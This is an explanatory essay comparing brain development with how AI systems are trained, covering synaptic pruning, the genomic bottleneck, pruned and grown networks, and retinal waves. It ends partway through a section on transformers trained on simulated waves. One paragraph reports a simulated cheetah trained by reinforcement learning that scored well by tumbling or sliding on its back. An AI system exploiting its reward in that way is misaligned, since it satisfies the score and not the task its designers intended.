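# Brain development as an analogy for learning and agency in AI systems

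## How brains develop and how AI systems are trained

Developmental neuroscience studies how a nervous system forms and changes from embryo to adult. In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs acquire skills from data or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The two fields have traded ideas since the middle of the twentieth century. The perceptron, an early artificial network, was a simplified model of a neuron (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, *Local processors*, 2026). Brains and AI systems both turn experience into skill, and some AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people who build or study AI keep asking what they can learn from how brains develop. The answer may well differ between stages of development.

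### From embryo to adult brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when the input is strong enough, sends a signal of its own. It receives signals mostly through dendrites, which are short branching fibres, and sends them through a single long fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. *The Basics of Brain Development* (Stiles and Jernigan, 2010) gives the adult human brain more than 100 billion neurons and more than 60 trillion connections, though later counts put the number of neurons nearer 86 billion.

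The cells that will produce neurons appear in the third week after conception. At first, each divides into two cells like itself. From about day 42, a growing share of divisions produces one such cell and one neuron, which never divides again. According to Stiles and Jernigan, neuron production in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, ends around day 108. Except for a small number added later in a few regions, a newborn already has its neurons. Half or more of the neurons in a region normally die, mostly before birth.

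New neurons migrate to their places mostly in the first trimester and grow axons and dendrites mostly in the second and third, according to the review *MRI of the Neonatal Brain*. The growth cone, a structure at the axon's tip, steers towards some chemicals and away from others. The main pathway from the sense organs into the cortex is complete by about week 26. By then, neurons already fire without sensory input, which neuroscientists call spontaneous activity.

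Synapses form before birth and multiply quickly after it, but estimates of when their number peaks differ. Peter Huttenlocher's 1979 study, *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, found a maximum at one to two years, about 50% above the adult mean, and a decline until 16. *In the Light of Evolution* (2014) puts the peak near age five. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted dendritic spines, the small knobs that carry many synapses, in brains aged from newborn to 91 years. Childhood density was two to three times the adult value, and the decline lasted until about 30. They also point out that Huttenlocher had only one brain between the ages of 15 and 32, so the evidence that the decline ends at 16 was weak. The later end date deserves more trust, at least for the prefrontal cortex. The size of the childhood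 surplus is less certain, because Huttenlocher counted synapses and Petanjek's team counted spines.

This removal of connections is called pruning. At the same time, support cells wrap axons in a fatty sheath that speeds their signals, a process called myelination. Myelination is rapid in the first two or three years and continues into adulthood, with the prefrontal cortex among the later areas to myelinate. The brain reaches about 90% of its adult volume by age six, but it keeps changing long after that. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) studied scans of 4,216 people aged from birth to 90 and found that the trend in how the brain's wiring is organised changes at around ages nine, 32, 66 and 83. All these ages are approximate. Stiles and Jernigan warn that much of the timetable after birth is based on other species, often rodents,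 and on a small number of human post-mortems.

Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to change with experience. At many synapses, the connection strengthens when the sending cell's signal arrives while the receiving cell is active, and weakens when the two are out of step. This depends partly on the NMDA receptor, a channel in the receiving cell's membrane that opens only if the sending cell has released its chemical signal and the nearby membrane is already electrically active. Calcium then enters through the channel and can trigger a lasting change in the connection.

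Reward can also affect how synapses change. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (2025) simulates the circuit a songbird uses to learn its song. In the simulation, two inputs reach a neuron about 15 milliseconds apart and leave a temporary chemical trace at one synapse. If the song then comes out better than expected, a release of dopamine turns the trace into a change in the synapse's strength. The simulation is based on a detailed reconstruction of real cells, so it is good evidence that the wiring could work this way, but weaker evidence that it does.

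### From random weights to a trained model

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A weight is the nearest counterpart of a synapse, but only a loose one. Hu and colleagues note that most networks keep the same layout throughout training and change only the weights. A brain also gains and loses connections.

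Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Take a network with a single weight, *w* = 2, which predicts *wx*. For the input *x* = 2 it outputs 4, and the right answer is 6. With squared error as the loss *L*, the loss is 4. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction:

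*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With *η* = 0.05, the weight becomes 2.4, the output 4.8 and the loss 1.44. Large models update billions of weights in the same way, using an algorithm called backpropagation that computes each gradient by passing the error backwards through the layers.

Pretraining is the first, long phase of training, and it uses broad data. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. This is called self-supervised learning because the text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the data. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of good replies.

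In reinforcement learning the model acts and receives a score, or reward. A basic version changes each weight in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × ∂ ln *π*(*a*)/∂*w*

where *R* is the reward, *b* the average reward and *π*(*a*) the probability that the model gave to the action it took. Actions that did better than average become more likely. Developers group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "post-training", and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from there. Once a model goes into use, its developers usually freeze the weights. What it picks up during a task sits in its input or its notes, which is unlike anything in the life of a brain.

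### Who does the building

Jan Kirchner, a computational neuroscientist, sees the main contrast between brain development and AI training in how the builder relates to the thing built. A developing brain has to be useful before it is complete, because the animal must breathe, feed, coordinate its limbs and perhaps run away while the circuits for all this are still forming, and a lapse can kill it. Each neuron receives input from only a tiny fraction of the brain, usually fewer than 10,000 cells, and has to settle into a suitable role based on that local information. Nothing outside the circuit corrects it. The circuit's activity adds and removes synapses, and these changes alter its later activity.

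In machine learning the optimiser, the program that computes gradients and adjusts weights, is separate from the model. The optimiser can access every weight at once, and nobody needs to use the unfinished model during pretraining. Kirchner's best guess is that the biological arrangement makes development robust. As long as the local rule keeps operating, development tends to return to its course after a small disturbance.

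This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Brains broadcast some signals widely, such as dopamine, so a neuron is not limited to signals from its neighbours. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions generate the data for its next update, so it partly shapes its own training, although the rule that changes its weights is still external. Engineers can also choose local learning rules. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes multilayer networks in which each simulated excitatory neuron computes an error in its own dendritic compartment. Hu and colleagues think the case for such rules is strongest on hardware with limited memory and communication, and acknowledge that backpropagation remains highly effective on ordinary machines.

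### The parts of agency

Agency covers four abilities, and a system may have some of them without the rest.

| Part of agency | An infant | A software system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting actions | A baby lying alone kicks and babbles with nobody prompting it | A maintenance agent begins investigating a slow server before anyone has asked |
| Telling its own effects from other events | A baby turns towards a parent's finger on its cheek more than towards its own hand | A coding agent checks the edit history to find out whether its own change or a colleague's broke a test |
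| Choosing actions for their outcomes | A baby pulls a cloth to bring the toy on it within reach, and ignores the cloth when the toy lies beside it | A chess program compares the positions to which its possible moves lead |
| Keeping to a goal over time | A toddler goes back to looking for a lost ball after lunch | An agent resumes a long database transfer after a day's interruption |

A chess program can choose moves for their consequences better than any human, but it never decides to start a game. A newborn kicks without being prompted but does little to choose its movements for their consequences. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency more narrowly, as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and argues that neuroscientists underestimate its difficulty. In the essay's view, a map of the circuits for fighting and mating does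 not explain how an animal balances several aims at once. That point still holds, but the essay's doubts about whether agents built on language models could be trusted to submit a grant proposal through a government website have dated quickly.

An AI system can appear to pursue a goal persistently even if the network itself does not retain the goal, because a program may be feeding the original instructions back into the model before every step.

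### What an analogy can claim

The claim that an AI system is "like" a developing brain can mean several things. The strongest version is that the same manipulation has the same effect in both, for the same reason. Critical periods, windows in which missing or distorted experience has lasting effects, are a natural way to test this, because an experimenter can withhold early input from a kitten or from a network. Even if the results matched, the experimenter would still have to identify what causes the lasting effect, remove that cause in both systems and see the effect disappear in both.

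A weaker claim is that brains and artificial neural networks face the same problem but solve it differently. The best-tested example is credit assignment, which means working out which of a vast number of connections should change, and in which direction, when performance falls short. Backpropagation does this in artificial networks by giving each unit its own correction. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for something comparable in mice. They connected two groups of four or five neurons to a striped pattern on a screen, so that more activity in one group relative to the other turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle. Because they had set this rule themselves, they knew how each neuron affected the error, which is ordinarily impossible to know in a living brain.

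They then compared activity in each neuron's outer dendrites with activity near its cell body. The dendritic signals were relatively strong while the error was shrinking in the helpful group, and while it was growing in the opposing group. This pattern appeared in all six mice. Each neuron was therefore receiving a signal suited to its own role, not just a general signal about the animal's performance. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that quiet those dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

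Brains and AI systems therefore share the problem and the broad idea of a tailored correction, but the mechanisms differ. The dendrites tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not its size. They also kept feedback and ordinary input in different parts of the cell, whereas standard training separates the two in time. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals instruct synapses to change or are part of the brain's ongoing computation, since quieting the dendrites could disrupt learning in either case.

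Sometimes two systems resemble each other only superficially. A child's cortex loses synapses, and an engineer deletes small weights from a trained model to save memory. Both lose connections, but that doesn't show whether the causes or benefits are related. If a change has a large effect on one system and none on the other, that is evidence that the resemblance is superficial. Calling infancy a "pretraining phase" doesn't specify whether the speaker means a superficial resemblance or a related cause or benefit.

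Engineers can use an analogy with the brain without settling any of this, because they judge it by whether the resulting system works better. An analogy can still fail that test. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that combine this information across space. Their findings led computer-vision researchers to build separate modules for edges, shading and motion, but according to The Transmitter, the results were brittle for decades.

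The comparison must be stronger if it is used to understand or forecast AI. If the same cause operates in brains and AI networks, a result in animals is a reason to expect that result in an untested network. If they share only a problem, biology shows that a solution exists, but not which one engineers will find or when. If they are merely alike, the comparison can't support a forecast, though it may suggest an experiment.

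### The child machine and the bitter lesson

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine". An engineer would program a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, rather than program an adult mind directly. Turing guessed that a child's brain contains little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and he expected to try several child machines before finding a good one.

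In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, Doya and Taniguchi (2019) argue that agents should first acquire the ability to survive and reproduce, then explore under rewards of their own, and only later learn what people want from them. In the experiments they cite, small wheeled robots sought battery packs and exchanged software "genes", and evolved their own reward functions over 40 simulated generations. These robots fall far short of human flexibility, and Doya and Taniguchi admit that their proposal may look like a daydream.

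In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a different conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation win by a large margin, while building in human knowledge helps only for a time. In chess, for example, according to Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026), brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs designed around expert knowledge.

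Turing and Sutton both want machines that learn and have little built-in expertise, but they disagree about how much a machine's initial design and teaching matter. If these matter as much as Turing's child-machine programme supposes, a feature borrowed from development should give a learner an advantage over others with the same data and computation, and that advantage should last as data and computation increase. On Sutton's view, the advantage should shrink. Researchers can test this by training networks with and without the feature at several sizes, since a success on one small network would fit either view.

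## How genes, growth and pruning build the wiring

The human genome is far too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which gives about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A wiring list would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits, and an adult brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses:

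10¹⁴ × 36 bits ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair described only wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument with slightly different counts in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), putting the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, a little higher than the essay's figures give. Even with 60 trillion synapses, the ratio is about 360,000. The article *Lost in translation* considers an estimate that allows only one bit per synapse, and the brain still needs some 17,000 times more information than the genome has.

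In a small enough animal, the genome could specify every connection between neurons individually. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would take 302 × 302, or about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. The wiring is in fact largely the same from worm to worm within an inbred strain.

A mammal's genes have to encode rules for wiring its brain. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells with matching surface molecules, or repeat one small circuit many times. The calculation doesn't show how much of the wiring such rules determine. A short rule could specify all the wiring of a very regular brain, but an irregular brain must get the rest of its wiring from experience, its own activity or chance.

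### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck", and argues that it is useful. A newborn that already functions at 98% of its adult level will tend to outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, so evolution favours innate ability. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for example, still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador thinks that because everything innate must pass through the genome, evolution keeps generic rules that work in many circumstances. The marbled lungfish provides weak evidence for his view. Its genome is more than 40 times larger than ours, so the human one could have been bigger, but much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive.

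Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built the idea into artificial networks. A large network performed the task, and a much smaller one, standing in for the genome, generated its weights. For a handwritten-digit task, they gave every neuron in the large network a ten-digit binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags of real cells. The small network received the labels of two neurons and output the strength of their connection. They trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, used it to regenerate the large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times. Then they measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training.

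| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the digit network's generated weights, it scored 10%, the same as guessing. Its ability therefore depended on how the weights were arranged. On the video game BeamRider, the network maintained its performance under compression of about 3,500-fold.

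The results on later learning were more mixed. The photograph networks started ahead but learned no faster than ordinary ones. A generator trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits. Moving from photographs to house numbers worked better. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained weights. Carrying over the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers seem to hold what generalised, and the early stages of visual systems are also the most alike across species.

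The most suggestive result for AI came from a simulated running cheetah. When its network was trained from random weights, the cheetah often found odd ways to score well, such as tumbling or sliding along on its back. Cheetahs with networks generated through the bottleneck ran conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. But this was one task with only 4.9-fold compression, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

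These experiments show that a compact rule can produce a network that works before any training. They are weaker evidence about how evolution found such rules, because in each cycle the trained weights reshape the "genome". Animals don't pass on what they learn in this way, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. The compression also falls at least a hundredfold short of what a human brain would need. They calculate that the smallest possible generator grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, which is encouraging, but a generator that small might not produce a network that performs well.

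Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tried a similar generator on recurrent networks, which can hold a memory because their activity loops back. Their network was a chain of identical modules, and each added module handled a harder memory task, such as deciding whether the last *N* binary digits contain an odd number of ones. With 80 neurons per module, a chain that handles *N* = 40 has 38 links of 6,400 weights each, or about 243,000 weights to learn. When a small generator produced the links, the number of trained values hardly rose with *N*.

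When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated chains also withstood random disturbances better than the other kind of network. Some of that advantage may be an artefact, because the disturbances had the same absolute size in both kinds of network even though the weights differed in size.

### What is there before learning

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks human genes build in quite a lot of ability. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), she argues for six systems of "core knowledge" that emerge early in infancy, guide later learning and keep working throughout life. They concern objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social partners. In one experiment from this tradition, published in 2009, newborns looked longer at pictures in which the number of objects matched the number of sounds they were hearing, though they had had almost no chance to learn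 this by looking.

Critics mostly dispute the explanation rather than the findings. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) praise the evidence Spelke compiled, but object that her theory treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and so leaves out how it develops. They seem right on this point. An ability present at birth needed no experience of the visible world, but it may still have needed activity in the womb, such as the retinal waves that stimulate the visual system before the eyes open. It is also hard to say where learning begins, since surrounding tissue changes how embryonic cells function before a brain has formed.

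Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. Genes could still determine which areas connect and what rule changes their synapses, as long as the connection strengths start without useful content.

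One objection is that this last condition may rule out very little, because innate information in the layout or the learning rule can reach the weights almost at once. In an extreme case, the first step of the rule could set every weight to its adult value, and the system would still count as learning from scratch. Another objection is that the starting weights in a real cortex may not be random, since neurons descended from the same parent cell may be wired together in a particular way.

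A defender of Byrnes can reply that the claim is about what the cortex computes. A program that did everything useful the cortex does, for the same reasons, might look like a learning algorithm with an uninformative starting point, even if the biological one is messier. Anatomy alone can't settle this, because the claim is about a program nobody has written.

Spelke and Byrnes disagree about whether the cortex processes objects and numbers usefully before it has had the relevant experience. They could still agree about what newborns can do, because Byrnes's division allows early abilities to come from the brainstem. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to show where in the brain a newborn's ability arises, and longer looking times don't show this.

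### Evolution, childhood or neither

The same dispute affects how to compare a trained model with a child. A child who learns a word from a few examples has inherited a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas an artificial network usually starts from random weights. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" describes how networks acquire their skills about as accurately as "supervised learning" does. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, and the few examples in a later prompt or fine-tuning set to a child's experience.

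Evolution resembles pretraining in function, but the two work by very different mechanisms. Both extract regularities from an enormous amount of data and leave behind a system that can learn new things quickly. But evolution changes wiring only through the genome, and its signal is the number of offspring. Pretraining changes each weight directly, example by example, and the developer then passes on all the weights. A model with 10 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 20 gigabytes, more than 25 times as much as the human genome, so evolution can't be passing on a finished set of weights.

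Pretraining is more like childhood than evolution in that experience changes the connections of one particular network. But a child begins with wiring that evolution has already shaped, while a pretrained model has to acquire both the general starting point and the particular knowledge in a single process. So pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what childhood learning does. A raw comparison of how much data a child and a model need is therefore misleading, because it leaves out what the child inherited.

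Zador went further and predicted that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. This prediction has held up poorly. In 2019 Zador wrote that networks did not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and language models have since far surpassed that level without any genomic bottleneck. Their success does not explain how animals can function so soon after birth.

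### Overproduction, competition and stabilisation

Genetic rules bring axons and dendrites roughly to the right place. In many regions, the brain then makes far more synapses than it keeps. *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity* (Kirchner, Euler and colleagues, 2025) explains how this surplus could arise without being separately programmed.

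Their simulation places several neurons on a flat sheet of cortex that also contains scattered sites where an axon could form a synapse. Each site releases molecules that attract dendrites, regardless of how it fires. A dendrite grows towards the nearest site, makes a synapse and keeps it for a while. The sites are divided into groups, and those in the same group tend to fire together but independently of other groups, much as inputs from different sources might before the senses work.

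Once a synapse exists, its strength changes by a local rule:

Δ*w* = *post* × (*pre* − *offset*)

Here *pre* is the synapse's own recent activity, *post* is the activity in the nearby stretch of dendrite, and *offset* is a constant. With an offset of 0.5, for example, the change is +0.5 if the synapse and the dendrite around it are both active at a level of 1. The change is −0.5 if a neighbour has activated the dendrite while this synapse stayed silent, and zero if the dendrite is quiet. Neighbours that fire together therefore strengthen each other, while a synapse that keeps firing out of step with its neighbours weakens. The effect fades with distance.

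When a synapse becomes too weak, it detaches. The branch that carried it shrinks back to the nearest stable synapse, the last fork, or the cell body. The vacated site can then attract another dendrite.

Over 72 simulated hours, this produces three phases. Synapses first accumulate quickly because dendrites connect to almost any partner within reach. Their number then falls as the learning rule removes poorly synchronised inputs, and finally additions and removals balance. A dendrite shows no preference among the groups at the peak, but by the end most of its inputs come from two or three of them. The overshoot occurs because dendrites grow faster than synaptic strengths change, so a dendrite forms many connections before the rule can remove the poorly synchronised ones.

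Real neurons show similar competition. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* (Imai, 2025) reviews work on cells in the mouse's smell system that begin with several main dendrites and keep one. Spontaneous activity helps determine which dendrite remains, and signals inside the cell then prune the others but spare that one.

The dendrite model reproduces the rapid growth and later removal of synapses seen in young mice, but it covers only days, so it doesn't directly account for the loss of spines in the human prefrontal cortex, which continues until about age 30. The model also depends on axons staying fairly still. Dendrites had difficulty stabilizing when sites moved with a median lifetime of 1.8 hours, though at 18 hours the results were much as before. Kirchner and colleagues also note that blocking spontaneous activity in animals leaves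 the overall shape of dendrites much the same, and mainly disturbs how many synapses form and with which partners.

### Removing weights from a trained network

Engineers also prune artificial neural networks. In magnitude pruning, they train a network, delete the weights closest to zero, and often train the remaining weights a little more. This can remove 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, according to Shuvaev and colleagues. That result shows that the trained network had more weights than it needed, but not whether it needed the extra weights while it was learning.

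In 2019 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested what they called the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one, the "winning ticket", whose random starting weights happen to let it learn well on its own. They trained a network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their original values and trained it again. On small image tasks, networks with 10–20% of the original weights, or fewer, performed as well as the full one. They learned less well when the surviving weights were given new random values, which suggested that the original values mattered. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues found that for larger image networks the method worked reliably only if they reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began, so lucky starting values were not enough without some early learning.

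As in the growing brain, a large initial supply of connections improves the odds that some will be useful. But Frankle and Carbin had to train the full network to find out which weights to keep, so their result explains why a surplus might help without offering a way to exploit it with less computation.

During growth, a dendrite loses a synapse because it fires out of step with its neighbours. This happens long before the circuit is finished, so the loss changes what the circuit learns next, and it frees a site for a new connection. Magnitude pruning selects weights by their size after training, and the deleted connections normally stay deleted. An engineer can skip magnitude pruning and still have a working model, but the neuron in the dendrite simulation becomes selective by losing synapses.

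Pruning doesn't overcome the genome's limited capacity either, because specifying which connections survive also takes information. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that it takes about 260 terabytes for the human cortex, some 350,000 times the size of the genome.

Some recent methods come closer to growth by changing a network's structure while it trains. *FlowGenesis* (2026) adds and removes units based on how their activity statistics change over time. A related method from the same year, Self-Motivated Growing Neural Networks, also tracks how much the weights have been changing. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, want the field to go much further and build learning on variation and selection of structure within a single system. They object that ordinary training fits one average over all the data, so a new task tends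 to overwrite an old one. That problem is real, but it doesn't show that developmental rules are the best solution. Mixing old examples with new ones also reduces overwriting, though Erden and Faltings consider this impractical over a long lifetime.

### Networks grown from developmental rules

*MorphoNAS* (2025) takes the analogy more literally and grows the whole network from one cell on a grid, much as an embryo grows from a fertilised egg. Simulated chemicals spread and inhibit one another, and their local concentrations determine whether a cell divides, becomes a neuron or rests, and where axons grow. In one example, the cell grew into a network of 10 neurons and 36 connections after 200 steps.

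In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) used this system to grow 50,000 networks, each from a random genome of 54 numbers. Each network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. About 95% averaged fewer than 200 steps, and 769 networks, or 1.5%, were close to perfect. The high failure rate is only weak evidence against growth as a method, because the genomes had not gone through any selection.

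The researchers then let the weights change during the task, which the original system did not allow. Among 256 networks that had averaged between 350 and 450 steps, 93% improved under their best setting, by about 61 steps on average. The weakest group gained about two steps, so learning could improve a competent network but couldn't make up for bad wiring. Learning could also make performance worse, and no single setting suited all the networks. The best rule for the competent ones usually weakened connections between neurons that were active together, the opposite of what happens at many real synapses. The same was true of small random networks, so growth was not the cause.

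In all these experiments, a network only has to work once it has finished growing, but an animal has to cope at every age. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) made this a requirement in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*. They evolved a small generator that takes the positions of two neurons and the age of the animal, and outputs the connection between the neurons. A fixed schedule determined when neurons appeared, where they moved and how quickly they responded. One simulated nervous system, loosely based on a young zebrafish, grew from 80 to 164 internal neurons. Another, arranged in a ring, grew from 20 to 296.

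The simulated animals had to either turn and swim with moving stripes or swim towards a light. Some generators evolved at only the youngest or only the oldest age, and others at three, five or 15 ages spread across development. Every condition had the same number of practice episodes and five independent runs for each combination of body plan and task. The researchers then tested each generator at 11 ages.

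Generators evolved only at the start or only at the end of development generally failed as the network's age moved away from that point. Those evolved at several ages performed much more evenly, even at ages they had not evolved at, and three ages were often enough. With the ring and the moving stripes, all five runs evolved at three ages stayed stable throughout. The stripes were an easier task than the light. Generators evolved only on the fully grown network reached the highest training scores, so reliability at every age meant somewhat lower peak performance.

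Networks stayed stable in different ways. Some lost connections as they aged and others stayed dense. Some depended on neurons born late, while others did about as well when the researchers removed those neurons. In 58 of the 60 runs that practised at several ages, age could affect the wiring the generator produced.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem Kirchner describes, of a brain that must be useful before it is complete. It still leaves out the hardest part, because age stayed fixed within each trial, so no network had to keep swimming while its connections were changing, and none learned from experience. Fehrman and colleagues also prescribed the course of growth and kept the body's size and mechanics constant. The networks had at most a few hundred neurons, so the result can't show whether the same training would help a large model that keeps changing after people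 start using it.

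## Brain activity before the senses work

The genome can't specify each connection between eye and brain, so the connections are only roughly ordered when they first grow. A mouse's eyes stay shut for two weeks after birth, and much of the process by which the connections become more precise in that time depends on activity that starts in the eye itself. Other developing senses are also spontaneously active, and newborn animals twitch in their sleep, but neuroscientists know most about vision.

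### Waves across the retina

The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along the axons of its ganglion cells. Before vision begins, neighbouring ganglion cells fire in a burst that spreads to the cells beside them, creating a wave of firing that moves across the retina. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these waves in the mouse.

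| Stage | Age | What drives the waves | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Embryonic day 16 to birth | Direct junctions between cells, and acetylcholine | Diffuse and variable |
| II | Birth to about day 10 | Acetylcholine from starburst amacrine cells, which lie inside the retina | Slow and coherent, about one a minute |
| III | About day 10 until the eyes open, around day 14 | Glutamate from bipolar cells, which later pass on signals from light | Faster, with cells that respond to light firing before cells that respond to darkness |

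Ganglion cells send the waves to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps an animal turn towards things, and to a relay station in the thalamus, which connects to the visual cortex. The review *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings from living mice in which activity in the colliculus matched the retinal waves in place and time. The waves also set off bursts of activity in the cortex. According to *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex*, this happens in a mouse's first week, when visual stimulation can't yet activate the visual cortex.

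Waves can sharpen a map because neighbouring cells fire together and distant cells usually don't. Suppose a neuron in the relay station starts with weak inputs from three ganglion cells, A, B and C. A and B are next to each other, and C is far away. The neuron fires only when two inputs arrive at once. Its synapses follow the learning rule from the dendrite simulation, with an offset of 0.5, but the rule uses the activity of the whole cell instead of the nearby dendrite.

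When a wave crosses A and B, the neuron fires. The synapses from A and B each gain 0.5, and the silent one from C loses 0.5. When a wave crosses C alone, the neuron does not fire and no synapse changes. After enough waves, the neuron responds only to the part of the retina that contains A and B. The same process can separate the inputs from the two eyes, as long as waves seldom occur in both eyes at once. *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) reviews experiments that used drugs, altered genes and light to test how the waves contribute to both kinds of order.

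Disrupting the waves also blurs the map from the relay station to the cortex, according to the review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*. The review cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted axons from the retina into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed groups of cells tuned to the orientation of lines. It attributes this result to the statistics of spontaneous activity. But the rerouted pathway can also carry signals from ordinary sight once the eyes open, so the experiment is better evidence that input shapes the cortex than that the waves produced these groups of cells.

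*Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* studied mice with greatly reduced waves and mice raised in darkness, and concludes that neither waves nor vision organise orientation selectivity in the retina. But mice with reduced waves have disturbed orientation selectivity in the colliculus, so the waves seem to matter more for this next stage of processing.

### Waves that resemble forward movement

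The waves only need to make neighbouring cells fire together to sharpen a map. *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge et al., 2021) found that the waves may also prepare the brain for optic flow, the streaming of the scene across the retina as an animal moves. For a few days before a mouse's eyes open, its waves tend to travel from the temple side of the retina to the nose side, the same direction the scene will move when the mouse runs forwards. This bias depends on the circuit that adult mice use to detect the direction of motion. When Ge and colleagues blocked the bias for a prolonged period, neurons in the colliculus became less selective for direction.

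Another experiment complicates the explanation. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps* describes mice that lacked part of an acetylcholine receptor and so didn't have normal waves in their first week. Their later waves still had the usual directional bias, but the retina's selectivity for horizontal motion almost disappeared. The relevant cells were present and responded to light, but they were poorly tuned to direction. Depriving other mice of visual experience made little difference. The bias is therefore not enough to produce normal selectivity, and the earlier waves contribute something that the researchers couldn't identify. Other experiments suggest that the receptor defect also affects the bias, which would make the two influences harder to separate.

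### Transformers trained on simulated waves

If waves work as training input, an artificial network should be able to learn from them too. In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (2008), Albert, Schnabel and Field called learning from such activity "innate learning" and proposed that the brain learns in a similar way before and after the eyes open. Their algorithm developed edge detectors from simulated spontaneous activity. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (2014), Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott used a rule that favours slowly changing features and obtained artificial units that, like complex cells, respond to an edge anywhere within a small area.

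In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) looked for organisation across an entire network. They chose transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, because transformers have little built-in knowledge of images. Convolutional networks, an older type common in computer vision, are designed to detect small local patterns, so they show some brain-like organisation even before training.

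The input was 160,000 frames of simulated waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. Each frame measured 64 × 64 pixels, and the network divided it into 64 square patches. The network represented each frame as a list of numbers. Training made the representations of three frames from the same 300 milliseconds more alike, and those of frames from different times less alike. This is self-supervised learning, because the order of the frames takes the place of labels. The networks had four to six layers and 23 to 36 million weights, and the researchers trained each size from three random starting points.

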